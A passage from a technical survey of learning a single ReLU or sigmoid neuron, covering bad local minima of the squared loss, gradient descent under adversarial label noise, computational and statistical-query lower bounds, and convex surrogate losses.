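The best neuron is w* = −K, with loss ¼. There is also a local minimum at w = 1, with loss K²/4, and gradient descent with a step size of at most 2 converges to it from every w > 0. For K = 10, the two losses are 0.25 and 25. The second loss is K² times the first, so no constant bounds this ratio over all such data sets.

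In the noiseless setting, the loss never rises on the straight line from any w to the true vector. Here it rises from 25 at w = 1 to 25.25 at w = 0 before falling to 0.25 at w = −10. The point w = 1 is a strict local minimum with second derivative ½, so theorems about escaping saddles do not apply to it. No test based on derivatives can detect the problem either, because for w > 0 the label K enters the loss only as the additive constant K²/4. The gradient and the second derivative near w = 1 are therefore the same for K = 10 as for K = 0, when w = 1 is the perfect fit. The loss is higher for K = 10, but a learner who doesn't know OPT can't tell whether a loss of 25 comes from a bad neuron or from labels that no neuron fits.

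Starting at zero helps in this example, but not in general. With the convention σ′(0) = 1, the first step from w = 0 is proportional to E[yx] = (1 − K)/2, which is negative, so gradient descent goes to −K. If the second point is instead x = −0.1 with label 5, then E[yx] = 0.25, so gradient descent goes to w = 1, where the loss is 6.25, while the loss at w = −50 is 0.25.

### How many local minima there can be

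There can be very many bad local minima. Auer, Herbster and Warmuth proved in *Exponentially many local minima for single neurons* (1995) that, for a neuron with the logistic activation 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the sum of squared errors over n suitable examples in d dimensions has at least ⌊n/d⌋^d distinct local minima. For example, ten examples in two dimensions can produce at least 25.

The construction starts in one dimension. The logistic function is nearly constant far from zero, so the squared error on an example (x, y) is nearly flat except in a stretch of w around zero, which is narrow if x is large. Suppose the error on a data set already has several local minima at positive w, and we add an example with a very large x and a label that only a positive w can fit exactly. The new example's error dips at a w very close to zero and is nearly flat around the existing minima, so those minima remain.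 The old error is nearly constant near zero, so the dip becomes an additional minimum. By induction, n examples can give n minima.

Two examples can be enough to create a local minimum that is not global. Auer and colleagues plot the summed error for x = 10 with label 0.55 and x = 0.7 with label 0.25. The error has a minimum of 0.064 near w = 0.01 and another of 0.30 near w = −1.57, and it rises to 0.32 between them.

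To extend this to d dimensions, they place a copy of the one-dimensional data set on each axis. The error then splits into d terms, one for each weight, so every combination of one-dimensional minima is a minimum of the total error. With n/d examples per axis, this gives (n/d)^d minima. For a neuron with a bias, they obtain ⌊n/2d⌋^d minima under symmetry conditions that the logistic function and the squared loss meet. They leave open whether natural data also produce exponentially many minima.

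The one-dimensional step needs a bounded loss, so it fails for a ReLU, whose squared error keeps growing on the active side. Without a bias, the loss of a one-dimensional ReLU neuron is one parabola for w > 0 and another for w < 0, so it has at most two strict local minima however many examples there are. The step to d dimensions still works. Placing the two-point example on every axis, with label 1 at eᵢ and label K at −eᵢ, gives 2d examples and 2^d strict local minima, which is 1,024 minima in ten dimensions. Gradient descent from a random start with symmetric signs reaches the best one with probability 2^(−d).

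For the ReLU, the number of strict local minima also has an upper bound. The n hyperplanes w·xᵢ = 0 divide the space of weights into cones, and in each cone the loss is a convex quadratic with at most one strict minimum. In two dimensions there are at most 2n cones, so ten examples give at most 20 strict local minima.

Auer and colleagues also used the ray argument from the noiseless setting to show that when some neuron fits all the labels, all minima form a single connected surface of zero error. This result needs a strictly increasing activation, such as the logistic function. With a ReLU, the loss can still have flat regions where it is positive, as the axis data showed. Auer and colleagues also point out that replacing the squared loss with a "matching" loss makes the problem convex, which a later section discusses.

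### What label noise does to the gradient

The positive results all start by splitting the inner product of the gradient with w − w* into two parts:

∇F(w)·(w − w*) = E[1(w·x > 0) (σ(w·x) − σ(w*·x)) (w − w*)·x] + E[1(w·x > 0) (σ(w*·x) − y) (w − w*)·x].

The first expectation, the clean term, is what the inner product would be if w* had produced the labels. As in the noiseless setting, no input contributes a negative amount to it. The second expectation, the noise term, contains the errors of the best neuron and can have either sign. Gradient descent with small steps approaches w* as long as the clean term outweighs the noise term.

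The noise term vanishes if the labels are correct on average, meaning that E[y | x] = σ(w*·x) for every input. In that case F(w) = G(w) + OPT, so F has the same gradient as the noiseless loss G. Every earlier result about the full distribution still holds, including the negative ones. With a finite sample, the errors cancel only approximately. For this setting, *Agnostic Learning of a Single Neuron with Gradient Descent* proves that gradient descent from zero reaches a loss of at most OPT + ε using roughly 1/ε² examples, up to logarithmic factors. The theorem assumes bounded inputs that satisfy the spread condition, a best neuron of length at most 1, and label noise with Gaussian-like tails whose size may depend on x.

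With arbitrary labels, the noise term can pull consistently in the wrong direction. Frei, Cao and Gu bound it with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If no input is longer than B, they obtain

∇F(w)·(w − w*) ≥ A(w) − B √(2·OPT) ‖w − w*‖,

where A(w) is the active error, measured here against the outputs of w*. (The paper omits the factor √2, which affects only constants.) A run from zero starts at distance at most 1 from w*, and the proof shows that it stays within that distance. They therefore replace ‖w − w*‖ with 1. As long as A(w) is larger than a constant times B√OPT, each step lowers the squared distance by at least a fixed amount proportional to B√OPT, so A(w) must drop to the order of B√OPT after a number of steps proportional to 1/√OPT. The spread condition then turns a bound on the active inputs into a bound on all inputs.

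Gradient descent reaches a loss of order √OPT + ε after on the order of 1/ε² steps, using on the order of 1/ε⁴ examples. The labels must be bounded, and the guarantee applies to the best iterate, not the last one. Since OPT is below 1, √OPT is larger than OPT. When OPT is 0.0001, for example, √OPT is 0.01, a hundred times as large. The hidden constant also grows with B, the bound on input length. Awasthi and colleagues point out that standard Gaussian inputs have length about √d, so the bound becomes √(d·OPT).

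For strictly increasing activations, Frei and colleagues prove a constant factor without a spread condition. If the slope lies between γ and 1 on the relevant range, the constant is 12/γ³ + 2, which is 12,002 for a leaky ReLU with slope 0.1 on negative inputs. A positive slope helps in the two-point example because the point x = −1 still contributes to the gradient when w > 0, and its contribution grows with K. With this leaky ReLU, the bad minimum exists only for K < 10, and its loss is less than 26 times the lowest one. With the ordinary ReLU, the ratio is K², which is unbounded.

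Frei and colleagues were unsure whether √OPT was due to the ReLU itself or only to their analysis. It was due to their analysis, in which they replaced ‖w − w*‖ with 1.

### Where a small gradient is enough

Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues (2022), in *Learning a Single Neuron with Adversarial Label Noise via Gradient Descent*, keep the factor ‖w − w*‖ and obtain a constant factor for the ReLU. They call an input distribution well-behaved if it meets these conditions:

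- The inputs have mean zero and the identity matrix as covariance.
- In every projection onto at most two dimensions, the density is at least some constant L throughout a square of half-width R around the origin.
- In the same projections, the density falls off at least exponentially with distance.

The second condition is a form of the spread condition. Log-concave distributions, whose log-density is concave, are well-behaved after rescaling. They include Gaussians and uniform distributions on convex bodies.

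Under these conditions the argument is short. If the angle between w and w* is at most 90°, the wedge of inputs on which both neurons are active makes the clean term at least κ‖w − w*‖² for a constant κ > 0, as in the noiseless case. Because the covariance is the identity, E[((w − w*)·x)²] equals ‖w − w*‖², so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the noise term by √(2·OPT) ‖w − w*‖. Together,

∇F(w)·(w − w*) ≥ κ‖w − w*‖² − √(2·OPT) ‖w − w*‖.

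At a stationary point the left side is zero, so ‖w − w*‖ ≤ √(2·OPT)/κ. This gives G(w) ≤ ½‖w − w*‖² ≤ OPT/κ², and by the triangle inequality

F(w) ≤ (1 + 1/κ)² OPT.

In the half-space w·w* ≥ 0, a point where the gradient is small but not zero satisfies a similar bound. The theorem of Diakonikolas and colleagues allows a gradient of length up to 2√OPT and gives F(w) ≤ C·OPT/(L²R⁸) for a universal constant C. So if gradient descent reaches a small gradient in this half-space, it has found a good fit.

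For standard Gaussian inputs, integrating exactly over the 90° wedge gives κ ≈ 0.091 and a bound of about 144·OPT. Diakonikolas and colleagues estimate κ from a single small square inside the wedge. Their proof omits a cross term when expanding ((w − w*)·x)². Including it changes the estimate from the stated 7LR⁴/64 to LR⁴/192, so the theorem still holds, but with a worse constant.

The same reasoning applies to the bounded, spread-out inputs that Frei and colleagues consider, so gradient descent from zero also achieves a constant-factor approximation on these inputs. The constant depends on the largest eigenvalue of E[xxᵀ], because the covariance need not be the identity.

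### The stationary points on the other side

The restriction to w·w* ≥ 0 is necessary even for Gaussian inputs. Let v = (1, 0, …, 0) be the true vector, and let the label be x₁ when x₁ is positive and 0.1|x₁| when it is negative. The best neuron is v, which errs only when x₁ is negative, so OPT = 0.1²/4 = 0.0025. The neuron w = −0.1v matches the label on every input where it is active, so the gradient of the loss is zero there, but its loss is 0.25, which is 100 times OPT. The Hessian is half the identity matrix at both w and v. This is the two-point example with each point replaced by half of a Gaussian.

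The gradient formula for Gaussian inputs shows which starting directions this minimum affects. Gradient flow turns w towards −v if w starts within 16.4° of −v, and towards v if w starts outside this cone. In two dimensions, 9% of random directions lie in the cone, but in ten dimensions only about 1.5 in a million do.

For other label patterns, the inequality above still limits where bad stationary points can lie. Take ‖w*‖ = 1 and Gaussian inputs. If the angle between w and −w* is φ < 90°, then w is at least 1 away from w*, and κ is (φ − sin φ)/(2π) with φ in radians. Such a w can be a stationary point only if κ ≤ √(2·OPT). This confines bad stationary points only to within 82° of −w* when OPT = 0.0025, but to within 22° when OPT = 0.000001. Diakonikolas and colleagues also describe the bad stationary points as lying in a cone around −w*.

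They give two ways to avoid this cone. One works with any method that finds stationary points. After finding a point w⁰, the learner searches again among weights with w·w⁰ ≤ 0. If w⁰ was in the cone, then w*·w⁰ < 0, so w* is still in the search region. Repeating this on the order of d times produces at least one stationary point outside the cone, and the learner can choose among the points by comparing their losses. In the two-point example, finding w = 1 first would restrict the second search to w ≤ 0, which leads to −K.

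The other way is to start gradient descent at zero. With σ′(0) = 1, the first step in the Gaussian example is along E[yx] = 0.45v, towards v. More generally, as in the noiseless case, a run from zero that moves closer to w* stays within 90° of it. The inequality then applies at every later step, and the distance keeps shrinking until it is of order √OPT. The first step might not reduce the distance if the labels are very noisy, but for symmetric inputs that can happen only if OPT ≥ ‖w*‖²/8, and then the zero neuron already has loss at most 5.9·OPT.

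### How many examples this takes

The algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues is plain gradient descent on the squared loss, except that it draws a fresh batch of examples at each step and cuts off very large labels. If the best neuron has length at most W, it needs on the order of dW² examples, up to logarithmic factors in W, d and 1/ε. The number of steps is also polylogarithmic in 1/ε. (The printed theorem sets the step size proportional to ε, which is too small for so few steps. The proof uses a constant step size.)

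The dependence on 1/ε is so weak because a batch of about the same size is enough at every distance from w*, down to the level where label noise dominates. To make progress, gradient descent needs the error in the estimated gradient to be smaller than a fixed fraction of ‖w − w*‖. This tolerance shrinks as w approaches w*, but the neuron's errors on the examples shrink too, which reduces the random fluctuation of the estimate.

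*Approximation Schemes for ReLU Regression* (2020) had already achieved a constant-factor approximation for log-concave inputs by minimising a convex surrogate instead of the squared loss. According to Diakonikolas and colleagues, that method needs at least on the order of d/ε examples.

### Sigmoid activations need a penalty

Diakonikolas and colleagues describe essentially all stationary points as approximately optimal in their abstract. For the ReLU, this holds only on the side of w*. For sigmoid-shaped activations, it holds everywhere, but only if the loss includes a penalty (ρ/2)‖w‖².

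Without the penalty, an arbitrarily small amount of label noise can create a local minimum that is worse than the zero neuron, even with Gaussian inputs. The example uses the ramp activation, which equals its input between −1 and 1 and is constant on either side of that interval. The best neuron is e₁/ε, where e₁ is the unit vector along the first axis. It outputs the sign of x₁ except where |x₁| < ε. The labels equal the sign of x₁ where |x₁| ≥ 2ε and match the opposite neuron, −e₁/ε, where |x₁| < 2ε.

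The opposite neuron has a non-zero slope only for |x₁| < ε, where it fits the labels exactly, so the gradient of its loss is zero. Outside the wider band it predicts the wrong sign on every input. For small ε its loss is close to 2, while the zero neuron has loss ½ and the best neuron has loss of order ε.

Such points can occur only at distances of at least order 1/ε from the origin, where the activation is flat on nearly all inputs and a little noise can cancel the small gradient. A penalty with ρ of order ε³ is enough to pull w back from there without spoiling the good solutions. Gradient descent on the penalised loss then achieves a constant factor with about d/ε examples. The same penalty would not work for the ReLU, because the bad minimum in the Gaussian example above has length 0.1, closer to the origin than the best neuron, and a small penalty would barely move it.

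### Neurons with a bias

All of these results assume a neuron without a bias. For neurons with a bias, Awasthi and colleagues adapt the noiseless convergence proof to arbitrary labels. In the noiseless proof, gradient descent starts from a loss below that of the zero neuron. For arbitrary labels, they compare the learned neuron with the best neuron whose weight vector has length between 1/C₁ and C₁ and whose bias is at most C₂ in absolute value, for fixed constants C₁ and C₂.

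Their main theorem is for standard Gaussian inputs. Gradient descent starts with zero bias and a weight vector in a random direction, whose length is the absolute value of a Gaussian variable. With a step size proportional to 1/d, it reaches a loss of at most a constant times OPT, plus ε, within a number of steps polynomial in d and 1/ε. The probability of this is at least a constant that does not depend on d. This theorem uses gradients averaged over the full distribution. A second theorem covers finite samples, with a number of examples polynomial in d, 1/ε and the largest label.

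The key inequality again concerns the clean part of the gradient. If G(w) ≤ G(0) − δ, and w and w* have length at most B with their biases included, then

∇G(w)·(w − w*) ≥ γ‖w − w*‖², with γ proportional to δ⁹/B²⁸.

The proof follows the same steps as the noiseless one by Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, but γ no longer depends on the dimension.

The new difficulty is keeping G below G(0) − δ throughout the run, because gradient descent follows ∇F, not ∇G. For Gaussian inputs, the two gradients differ by a vector of length at most √(2·OPT). As long as ∇G is clearly longer than this, a short step along −∇F also lowers G. The key inequality implies that ∇G has length at least γ‖w − w*‖, so it can become too short only when ‖w − w*‖ is of order √OPT, and the loss is then already within a constant factor of OPT.

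The proven constants are far too pessimistic to predict performance. Suppose the best neuron has a unit weight vector and no bias. If gradient descent starts from a vector perpendicular to that weight vector, δ is at most 0.025, and it reaches this value when the starting vector has length 0.32. With B = 2, the ratio δ⁹/B²⁸ is then about 10⁻²³, and the factor multiplying OPT grows like 1/γ².

Gradient descent succeeds with only constant probability because the starting length and direction must both be suitable. Awasthi and colleagues suggest running it from several random starts, and a learner can then keep the iterate with the lowest loss on fresh examples. If the length of the best weight vector is unknown but lies between 1/M and M, the starting scale is a random power of two in that range. This lowers the probability of success by a factor of order log M.

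The theorem also holds for non-Gaussian inputs that have bounded fourth moments, do not concentrate in thin slabs, and satisfy a condition on two-dimensional projections that is weaker than requiring a density near the origin. This last condition is that, for most fixed values of the input's component in one direction, the average positive part of its component in a perpendicular direction is not close to zero. The slab condition still excludes data on a finite set of points, such as the two-point example.

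## Lower bounds on finding the best fit to arbitrary labels

Gradient descent reaches a constant multiple of OPT on well-behaved inputs, but not OPT itself. More data alone would not close this gap, because polynomially many examples already determine a near-optimal neuron if its weights are bounded. The obstacle is the time needed to find it. Some lower bounds on that time assume that a well-studied problem is hard, and they apply to every algorithm. Others need no hardness assumption but apply only to algorithms that use the data in a restricted way.

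### Hidden parities in Gaussian data

Goel, Karmalkar and Klivans (2019) proved the first bound for Gaussian inputs in *Time/Accuracy Tradeoffs for Learning a ReLU with respect to Gaussian Marginals*. They show that reaching loss OPT + ε is at least as hard as learning sparse parities with noise. In that problem, each example is a vector of d random signs, and its label is the product of the signs at a hidden set S of k positions, flipped with probability η < ½. The learner must find S. Trying every set takes on the order of d^k steps, and the fastest algorithm they cite takes about d^(0.8k). They assume that every algorithm needs time d^(Ω(k)), so the exponent must grow at least in proportion to k.

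Their reduction uses a ReLU learner to find S:

1. Multiply every sign by the absolute value of a fresh Gaussian number, which makes the inputs standard Gaussian without changing their signs. Replace the labels −1 and 1 with 0 and 1.
2. For each position j, delete that entry from all inputs and run the learner on the rest.
3. Measure the loss of the resulting neuron on fresh examples, and put j in S if the loss is not below a fixed threshold.

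If j is in S, the deleted sign was a fair coin flip, so the labels are independent of the remaining inputs. With the factor ½ that the paper drops, every neuron then has loss

¼‖w‖² − ‖w‖/(2√(2π)) + ¼ ≥ ¼ − 1/(8π) ≈ 0.2102.

If j is not in S, a neuron with equal weights on the positions in S does slightly better, provided that k is 2, 6, 10 and so on. Without noise, its loss is lower than 0.2102 by 0.033 for k = 2, by 0.00095 for k = 6 and by 0.000074 for k = 10. Noise multiplies this advantage by 1 − 2η. (The paper's proof divides by 1 − 2η instead, but its theorem has the right factor.)

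Running a learner d times therefore reveals S if its error ε is smaller than the advantage. Goel and colleagues prove that the advantage is at least 2^(−O(k)), so a learner with error ε can find S for some k proportional to log(1/ε). Under the assumption, the learner needs time d^(Ω(log(1/ε))).

This is consistent with the constant-factor guarantees, because the zero neuron has loss ¼ on these data, which is less than 1.2 times OPT for k ≥ 6. The reduction applies only to learners that output a neuron. The constant function ½ has loss ⅛, well below OPT, so a learner that may output any function can meet the target without finding S.

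### Gradient descent and statistical queries

Goel and colleagues also prove a bound on gradient descent that needs no hardness assumption. It relies on the fact that gradient descent uses the data only through averages. A statistical-query algorithm is any algorithm that works this way. It chooses a function q(x, y) and receives E[q(x, y)] with an error of at most τ, the tolerance. A correlational statistical-query algorithm uses the labels only in averages of the form E[y g(x)]. The gradient fits this form:

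∇F(w) = E[σ(w·x) x] − E[y · 1(w·x > 0) x].

The first average does not involve the labels, and the second is a correlation.

Parities are hard for such algorithms because any two different parities are uncorrelated. A function g with E[g²] = 1 can therefore have a correlation above τ with at most 1/τ² of them. For every other parity, 0 is a valid answer, so one query rules out at most 1/τ² candidates. With d = 100 and k = 10 there are 1.7 × 10¹³ candidates, and at tolerance 0.01 the theorem that Goel and colleagues use gives a lower bound of more than 800 million queries.

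The same argument applied to ReLU neurons shows that a correlational algorithm with tolerance 1/poly(d, 1/ε) needs d^(Ω(log(1/ε))) queries to reach OPT + ε. Gradient descent with gradients of that accuracy therefore cannot find the global minimum in polynomial time.

The bound does not cover stochastic gradient descent, which uses individual examples. Individual examples can provide much more information than averages. For instance, without noise, Gaussian elimination finds S from roughly d examples.

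### Why the exponent is a power of 1/ε

Brute force solves the parity instances in time d^(O(log(1/ε))), so a stronger bound requires different labels. *Near-Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLUs* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Zarifis, 2020) and *Statistical-Query Lower Bounds via Functional Gradients* (Goel, Gollakota and Klivans, 2020) independently use such labels to prove that any statistical-query algorithm, correlational or not, needs d^(poly(1/ε)) queries or a tolerance of d^(−poly(1/ε)) to reach OPT + ε. The fastest known algorithm also takes time d^(poly(1/ε)), which is polynomial in d for any fixed ε.

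Diakonikolas, Kane and Zarifis hide a direction v and let the label depend only on z = v·x. The label f(z) is always +1 or −1, and it is uncorrelated with 1, z, z², …, z^k but has a correlation of at least 1/poly(k) with σ(z).

For example, let the label be +1 if |z| lies between 0.509 and 1.594, and −1 otherwise. This label is uncorrelated with every polynomial of degree at most 3, but its correlation with σ(z) is 0.078. The best neuron along v has loss 0.494, compared with 0.5 for the zero neuron.

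A learner who examines a different direction u usually finds almost no correlation with the labels. When z is Gaussian, any function of z is a sum of uncorrelated Hermite polynomials, one of each degree. Replacing v by u multiplies the degree-j part of a correlation by (u·v)^j. Since f has no part of degree k or lower, any function of u·x with mean square 1 has correlation at most |u·v|^(k+1) with the labels. In 10,000 dimensions, a random u has |u·v| of about 0.01, so in the small case the correlation is about 10⁻⁸ or less.

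The hidden direction v can be any of exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions, so the learner needs either a tolerance of d^(−Ω(k)) or at least d^(Ω(k)) queries. As k grows, the best neuron's advantage over the zero neuron shrinks only polynomially, whereas for parities it shrinks exponentially. For a given ε, k can therefore be a power of 1/ε, which gives the exponent in these bounds.

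*The Optimality of Polynomial Regression for Agnostic Learning under Gaussian Marginals* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2021) shows that, for correlational algorithms, the exponent of the dimension in the complexity is proportional to the degree a polynomial needs to approximate the ReLU to within ε in root mean squared error. The hard labels are the part of the ReLU that low-degree polynomials cannot fit.

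The ReLU's squared Hermite coefficients fall as j^(−5/2) with the degree j, so the part of the ReLU above degree D has mean square of order D^(−3/2) and root mean square of order D^(−3/4). Setting the root mean square equal to ε gives D of order ε^(−4/3), so the lower bound is d^(Ω(ε^(−4/3))). Least-squares regression with polynomials of that degree matches this bound. The polynomials are large even for moderate accuracy. A polynomial of degree 10 approximates the ReLU with a root mean square error of 0.036, but in 100 dimensions it has 4.7 × 10¹³ coefficients.

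For general statistical-query algorithms, the same paper proves an exponent of order 1/ε, up from the previous (1/ε)^(1/36).

### A bound for every algorithm

Statistical-query bounds do not apply to algorithms that exploit individual examples. Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren (2023), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLU Regression*, remove this restriction by assuming that the learning with errors problem is hard. In that problem, a learner receives random vectors of integers modulo q, each paired with a number. The learner must tell whether the numbers are all inner products of the vectors with a secret vector, plus a little noise, or all completely random. They assume that this takes more than 2^(n^(1−c)) steps for a secret of dimension n and any fixed c > 0.

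They transfer this hardness to Gaussian inputs with the label (−1)^⌊x·s⌋, which alternates between +1 and −1 in thin stripes perpendicular to s. Under the assumption, no efficient algorithm can distinguish these labels from coin flips. A ReLU neuron with a bias has a correlation of order 1/‖s‖² with the stripes, so its loss is lower than the zero neuron's by order 1/‖s‖⁴. No neuron has this advantage on coin flips, so a learner that reaches OPT + ε for a small enough ε can tell the two cases apart.

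The resulting lower bound on running time is d^(Ω((ε log² d)^(−α))) for every α < ½, capped at 2^(d^0.99). It holds only when ε is somewhat smaller than 1/log² d, so it does not apply to a fixed ε.

### A strongly negative bias separates two classes of algorithms

These bounds all concern reaching error OPT + ε. For neurons without a bias, polynomial-time algorithms reach a constant multiple of OPT on Gaussian inputs and some broader families, as shown in *Robustly Learning a Single Neuron via Sharpness* (Wang, Zarifis and colleagues, 2023). When the best neuron may have any bias, Guo and Vijayaraghavan rule out a constant factor for correlational algorithms, but they also give a polynomial-time statistical-query algorithm that achieves one.

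A strongly negative bias is a problem because small wrong labels on many inputs change the squared loss only a little but can change the correlation E[yx] a lot. Suppose the inputs are one-dimensional and the best neuron is σ(x − 4), which is active on one input in 32,000. If the labels have no noise, the zero neuron has loss 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ and E[yx] is 0.000032. If every negative input instead gets the label 0.00008 rather than 0, the loss of σ(x − 4) is only 1.6 × 10⁻⁹, about a thousandth of the zero neuron's, but E[yx] falls to zero. Slightly larger noise makes E[yx] negative.

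In higher dimensions, Guo and Vijayaraghavan show how similar noise on the learned neuron's active inputs can turn gradient descent away from the best direction v.

A general statistical query can apply a nonlinear function to the label, and this removes the noise. Their algorithm computes the matrix

E[xxᵀ · 1(|y| ≥ 1/|b|)],

where b is the bias, and takes the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. In the example the threshold is 0.25, so the wrong labels of 0.00008 drop out. Wrong labels above the threshold are expensive in squared loss, so they can affect only a few inputs. Most of the remaining inputs therefore lie where v·x > |b|. Their mean square is at least b² along v but only 1 in perpendicular directions, so the eigenvector points nearly along v or −v.

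A modified gradient method then refines the direction. It reweights the inputs so that they centre on a point between the origin and the neuron's active region, where the neuron behaves like one with a moderate bias. The refinement uses only correlations and must start from a direction w with w·v ≥ 0.9, so the algorithm's advantage over correlational methods comes entirely from the thresholding step. The length and bias of the best neuron are unknown, so the algorithm tries a grid of values and keeps the neuron with the lowest loss.

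The lower bound for correlational algorithms again uses Hermite polynomials, and it needs no hardness assumption. Without a bias, 98% of the ReLU's mean square lies in degrees 0 to 2. With b = −4, only 0.3% does. As b falls, we can remove more of the low-degree part and still have labels that the neuron fits well. Labels built this way along nearly perpendicular directions are almost uncorrelated. To get within a fixed constant factor of the best fit, a correlational algorithm needs exponentially many queries or a tolerance of d^(−F(ε)), where F(ε) grows without limit as ε shrinks.

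### Unrestricted inputs

When the inputs and labels are arbitrary, even approximating the best fit to within a constant factor is computationally hard. If the labels are noiseless, linear programming finds a neuron that fits a finite sample perfectly, including on the axis data where gradient descent almost always fails, because the neuron only has to satisfy w·xᵢ = yᵢ for positive labels and w·xᵢ ≤ 0 for zero labels. Finding the best neuron for arbitrary labels is NP-hard. According to *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (2021), Hush and Šíma proved this kind of result for a single sigmoid neuron. Manurangsi and Reichman proved it for the ReLU in *The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)* (2018), as did Dey and co-authors independently.

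Manurangsi and Reichman reduce the set cover problem, which asks for the fewest subsets that together contain every element of a given set, to fitting a ReLU neuron. In outline, the neuron has one weight per subset and two auxiliary weights, which the data push towards 1 and towards a tiny number δ. Each element has a data point with label 0, which is fitted exactly only if 1 plus the weights of the subsets containing that element is at most zero. At least one of those weights must then be clearly negative, and its subset counts as chosen. Each subset has a data point with label δ, which is fitted exactly if the subset's weight is 0 and has squared error δ² if the subset is chosen. The loss is therefore proportional to the number of chosen subsets. Set cover is NP-hard to approximate within any constant factor, so the minimum loss is too.

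This argument applies only to learners that output a neuron. The 2022 theorem of Diakonikolas and colleagues also covers learners that may output any efficiently computable function. Its proof starts from the parity of K hidden signs out of n, which depends only on the sum of the K signs. The sum almost always lies within a range of width about t = K^(3/4), so a polynomial of degree O(t) can reproduce the parity there and stay negative elsewhere. For K = 2, the range does not need to be restricted, because (x₁ + x₂)²/4 equals 1 if the signs agree and 0 if they differ.

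The learner then receives the values of all products of up to O(t) signs instead of x. A polynomial in the signs is linear in these products, so a single ReLU neuron fits the labels almost perfectly. The new inputs have N = n^(O(t)) entries, but finding the parity takes n^(Ω(K)) statistical queries or a comparably small tolerance. Because t is much smaller than K, n^(Ω(K)) is larger than any polynomial in N. If the labels were instead coin flips between 0 and 1, every function would have loss at least ⅛. A learner with any constant-factor guarantee could therefore tell coin-flip labels from labels that a ReLU neuron fits almost perfectly.

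For statistical-query algorithms, this proof needs no assumption. For all algorithms, it relies on the assumption that refuting XOR formulas is hard. An XOR formula is a list of constraints, each fixing the product of K out of n unknown signs. The task is to distinguish random constraints from lists in which some choice of signs satisfies most of the constraints. Using NP-hardness instead would be difficult, because Applebaum, Barak and Xiao showed in 2008 that a standard proof of NP-hardness for learners with unrestricted outputs would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, which complexity theorists consider very unlikely.

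The problem remains hard even when the noise at each input is limited. *SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Single Neurons with Massart Noise* (2022) considers labels whose mean squared deviation from the best neuron is bounded at every input. In dimension M, the best neuron's squared error can be as small as exp(−Ω((log M)^(8/9))), but no efficient statistical-query algorithm achieves squared error below 1/poly(log M).

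### The assumptions in late 2026

| Inputs | Guarantee ruled out | Algorithms covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | OPT + ε in time d^(o(log(1/ε))) | those that output a neuron | sparse parity with noise |
| Gaussian | OPT + ε at cost below d^(poly(1/ε)) | statistical-query | none |
| Gaussian | OPT + ε, for small ε, in time below d^(poly(1/ε)) | all | learning with errors |
| Gaussian, any bias | C·OPT + ε | correlational | none |
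| Unrestricted | C·OPT | those that output a neuron | P ≠ NP |
| Unrestricted | C·OPT + ε | statistical-query | none |
| Unrestricted | C·OPT + ε | all | XOR refutation |

None of these bounds depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI refuted in October 2026. The refutation does affect a bound on training in few dimensions. With n data points in d dimensions, the space of weights divides into at most on the order of n^d cones. The loss is convex on each cone, and minimising it on each one finds the best neuron. *The Computational Complexity of ReLU Network Training Parameterized by Data Dimensionality* (2021) used the hypothesis to prove that this brute-force method is essentially optimal, a conclusion that is now unsupported. The paper's W[1]-hardness result, which is of the kind that Ye proved for stationarity testing, still holds.

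The refutation gives an algorithm for 3-SAT on N variables that takes 2^(o(N)) steps. This leaves P ≠ NP open and does not directly contradict the other assumptions. Translating learning with errors directly into 3-SAT needs at least on the order of n² variables, because the data contain a matrix of that size, and 2^(o(n²)) steps can be far more than the assumption rules out. For sparse parities, the translation needs at least d variables, and 2^(o(d)) steps can far exceed d^k when k is small. The XOR assumption rules out only polynomial-time algorithms, and 2^(o(N)) steps need not be polynomial.

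Learning with errors has the strongest theoretical support of the three average-case assumptions, because proofs link its typical instances to the hardest instances of lattice problems. Vasudevan (2026), writing four months before the refutation, calls the hardness of learning parity with noise a foundational assumption in cryptography, but notes that finding a comparable link for it is still a central open question. The known links work only for noise rates extremely close to ½. Goel, Karmalkar and Klivans make the stronger assumption that the sparse version is hard. It is stronger because an algorithm that finds arbitrary hidden sets also finds small ones.

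The XOR assumption has no such link, but the best efficient algorithm that Diakonikolas and colleagues cite is far from contradicting it when K is large. That algorithm needs about n^(K/2) constraints, while the assumption only requires the problem to be hard with n^(b√K log K) constraints for some constant b.

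## Replacing the squared loss with a convex surrogate

On the squared loss, gradient descent can stop at a wrong neuron because inactive inputs contribute nothing to the gradient. One remedy is to drop the factor 1(w·x > 0) and follow the vector

E[(σ(w·x) − y) x]

instead. Every input then pulls on the weights in proportion to its error, whether it is active or not. This vector is the gradient of another function, the convex surrogate

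S(w) = E[∫₀^{w·x} (σ(r) − y) dr].

The derivative of the integral with respect to its upper limit z = w·x is σ(z) − y, so by the chain rule its gradient in w is (σ(w·x) − y)x. Because σ never decreases, σ(z) − y never decreases as z grows, and the integral is convex in z. Since z is linear in w, the integral is also convex in w, and so is S, which is an average of such integrals.

For the ReLU, the integral equals ½σ(w·x)² − y(w·x). Comparing this with the squared loss gives

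S(w) = F(w) + E[y σ(−w·x)] − ½E[y²].

The last term is a constant, and the middle term adds y|w·x| for every inactive input with label y. In the one-point example, with x = 1 and y = 1, F is flat for negative w, while S(w) = ½max(0, w)² − w has slope −1 there. Gradient descent on S with step size 1 goes from −0.5 to 0.5 and then to 1.

The surrogate is also smooth. Its gradients at two points u and w differ by at most κ‖u − w‖, where κ is the largest eigenvalue of E[xxᵀ], so the gradient is continuous even on a finite sample. S is convex on every finite sample too, so any stationary point of S is a global minimum of S. S may have no minimum if some labels are negative. For a single input x = 1 with label −1, S(w) = w for all negative w, so S has no lower bound. Theorems about the surrogate therefore often restrict w to a ball.

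### The frozen weight and the two-point data

On the axis data in two dimensions, gradient descent on the squared loss started at (0.3, −0.2) and never moved the second weight. On the surrogate with the same step size of 1, the inactive input (0, 1) moves the second weight by ½ × 0.707 = 0.354, from −0.2 to 0.154. The neuron is then active on both inputs, so F and S have the same gradient, and the run converges to v.

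In d dimensions κ = 1/d, so the step size can be as large as d. With step size d, each negative weight gains 1/√d per step until it is positive, and the next step sets it to its correct value. Gradient descent therefore reaches v from every start, whereas on the squared loss it succeeds from a symmetric random start with probability 2^(−d).

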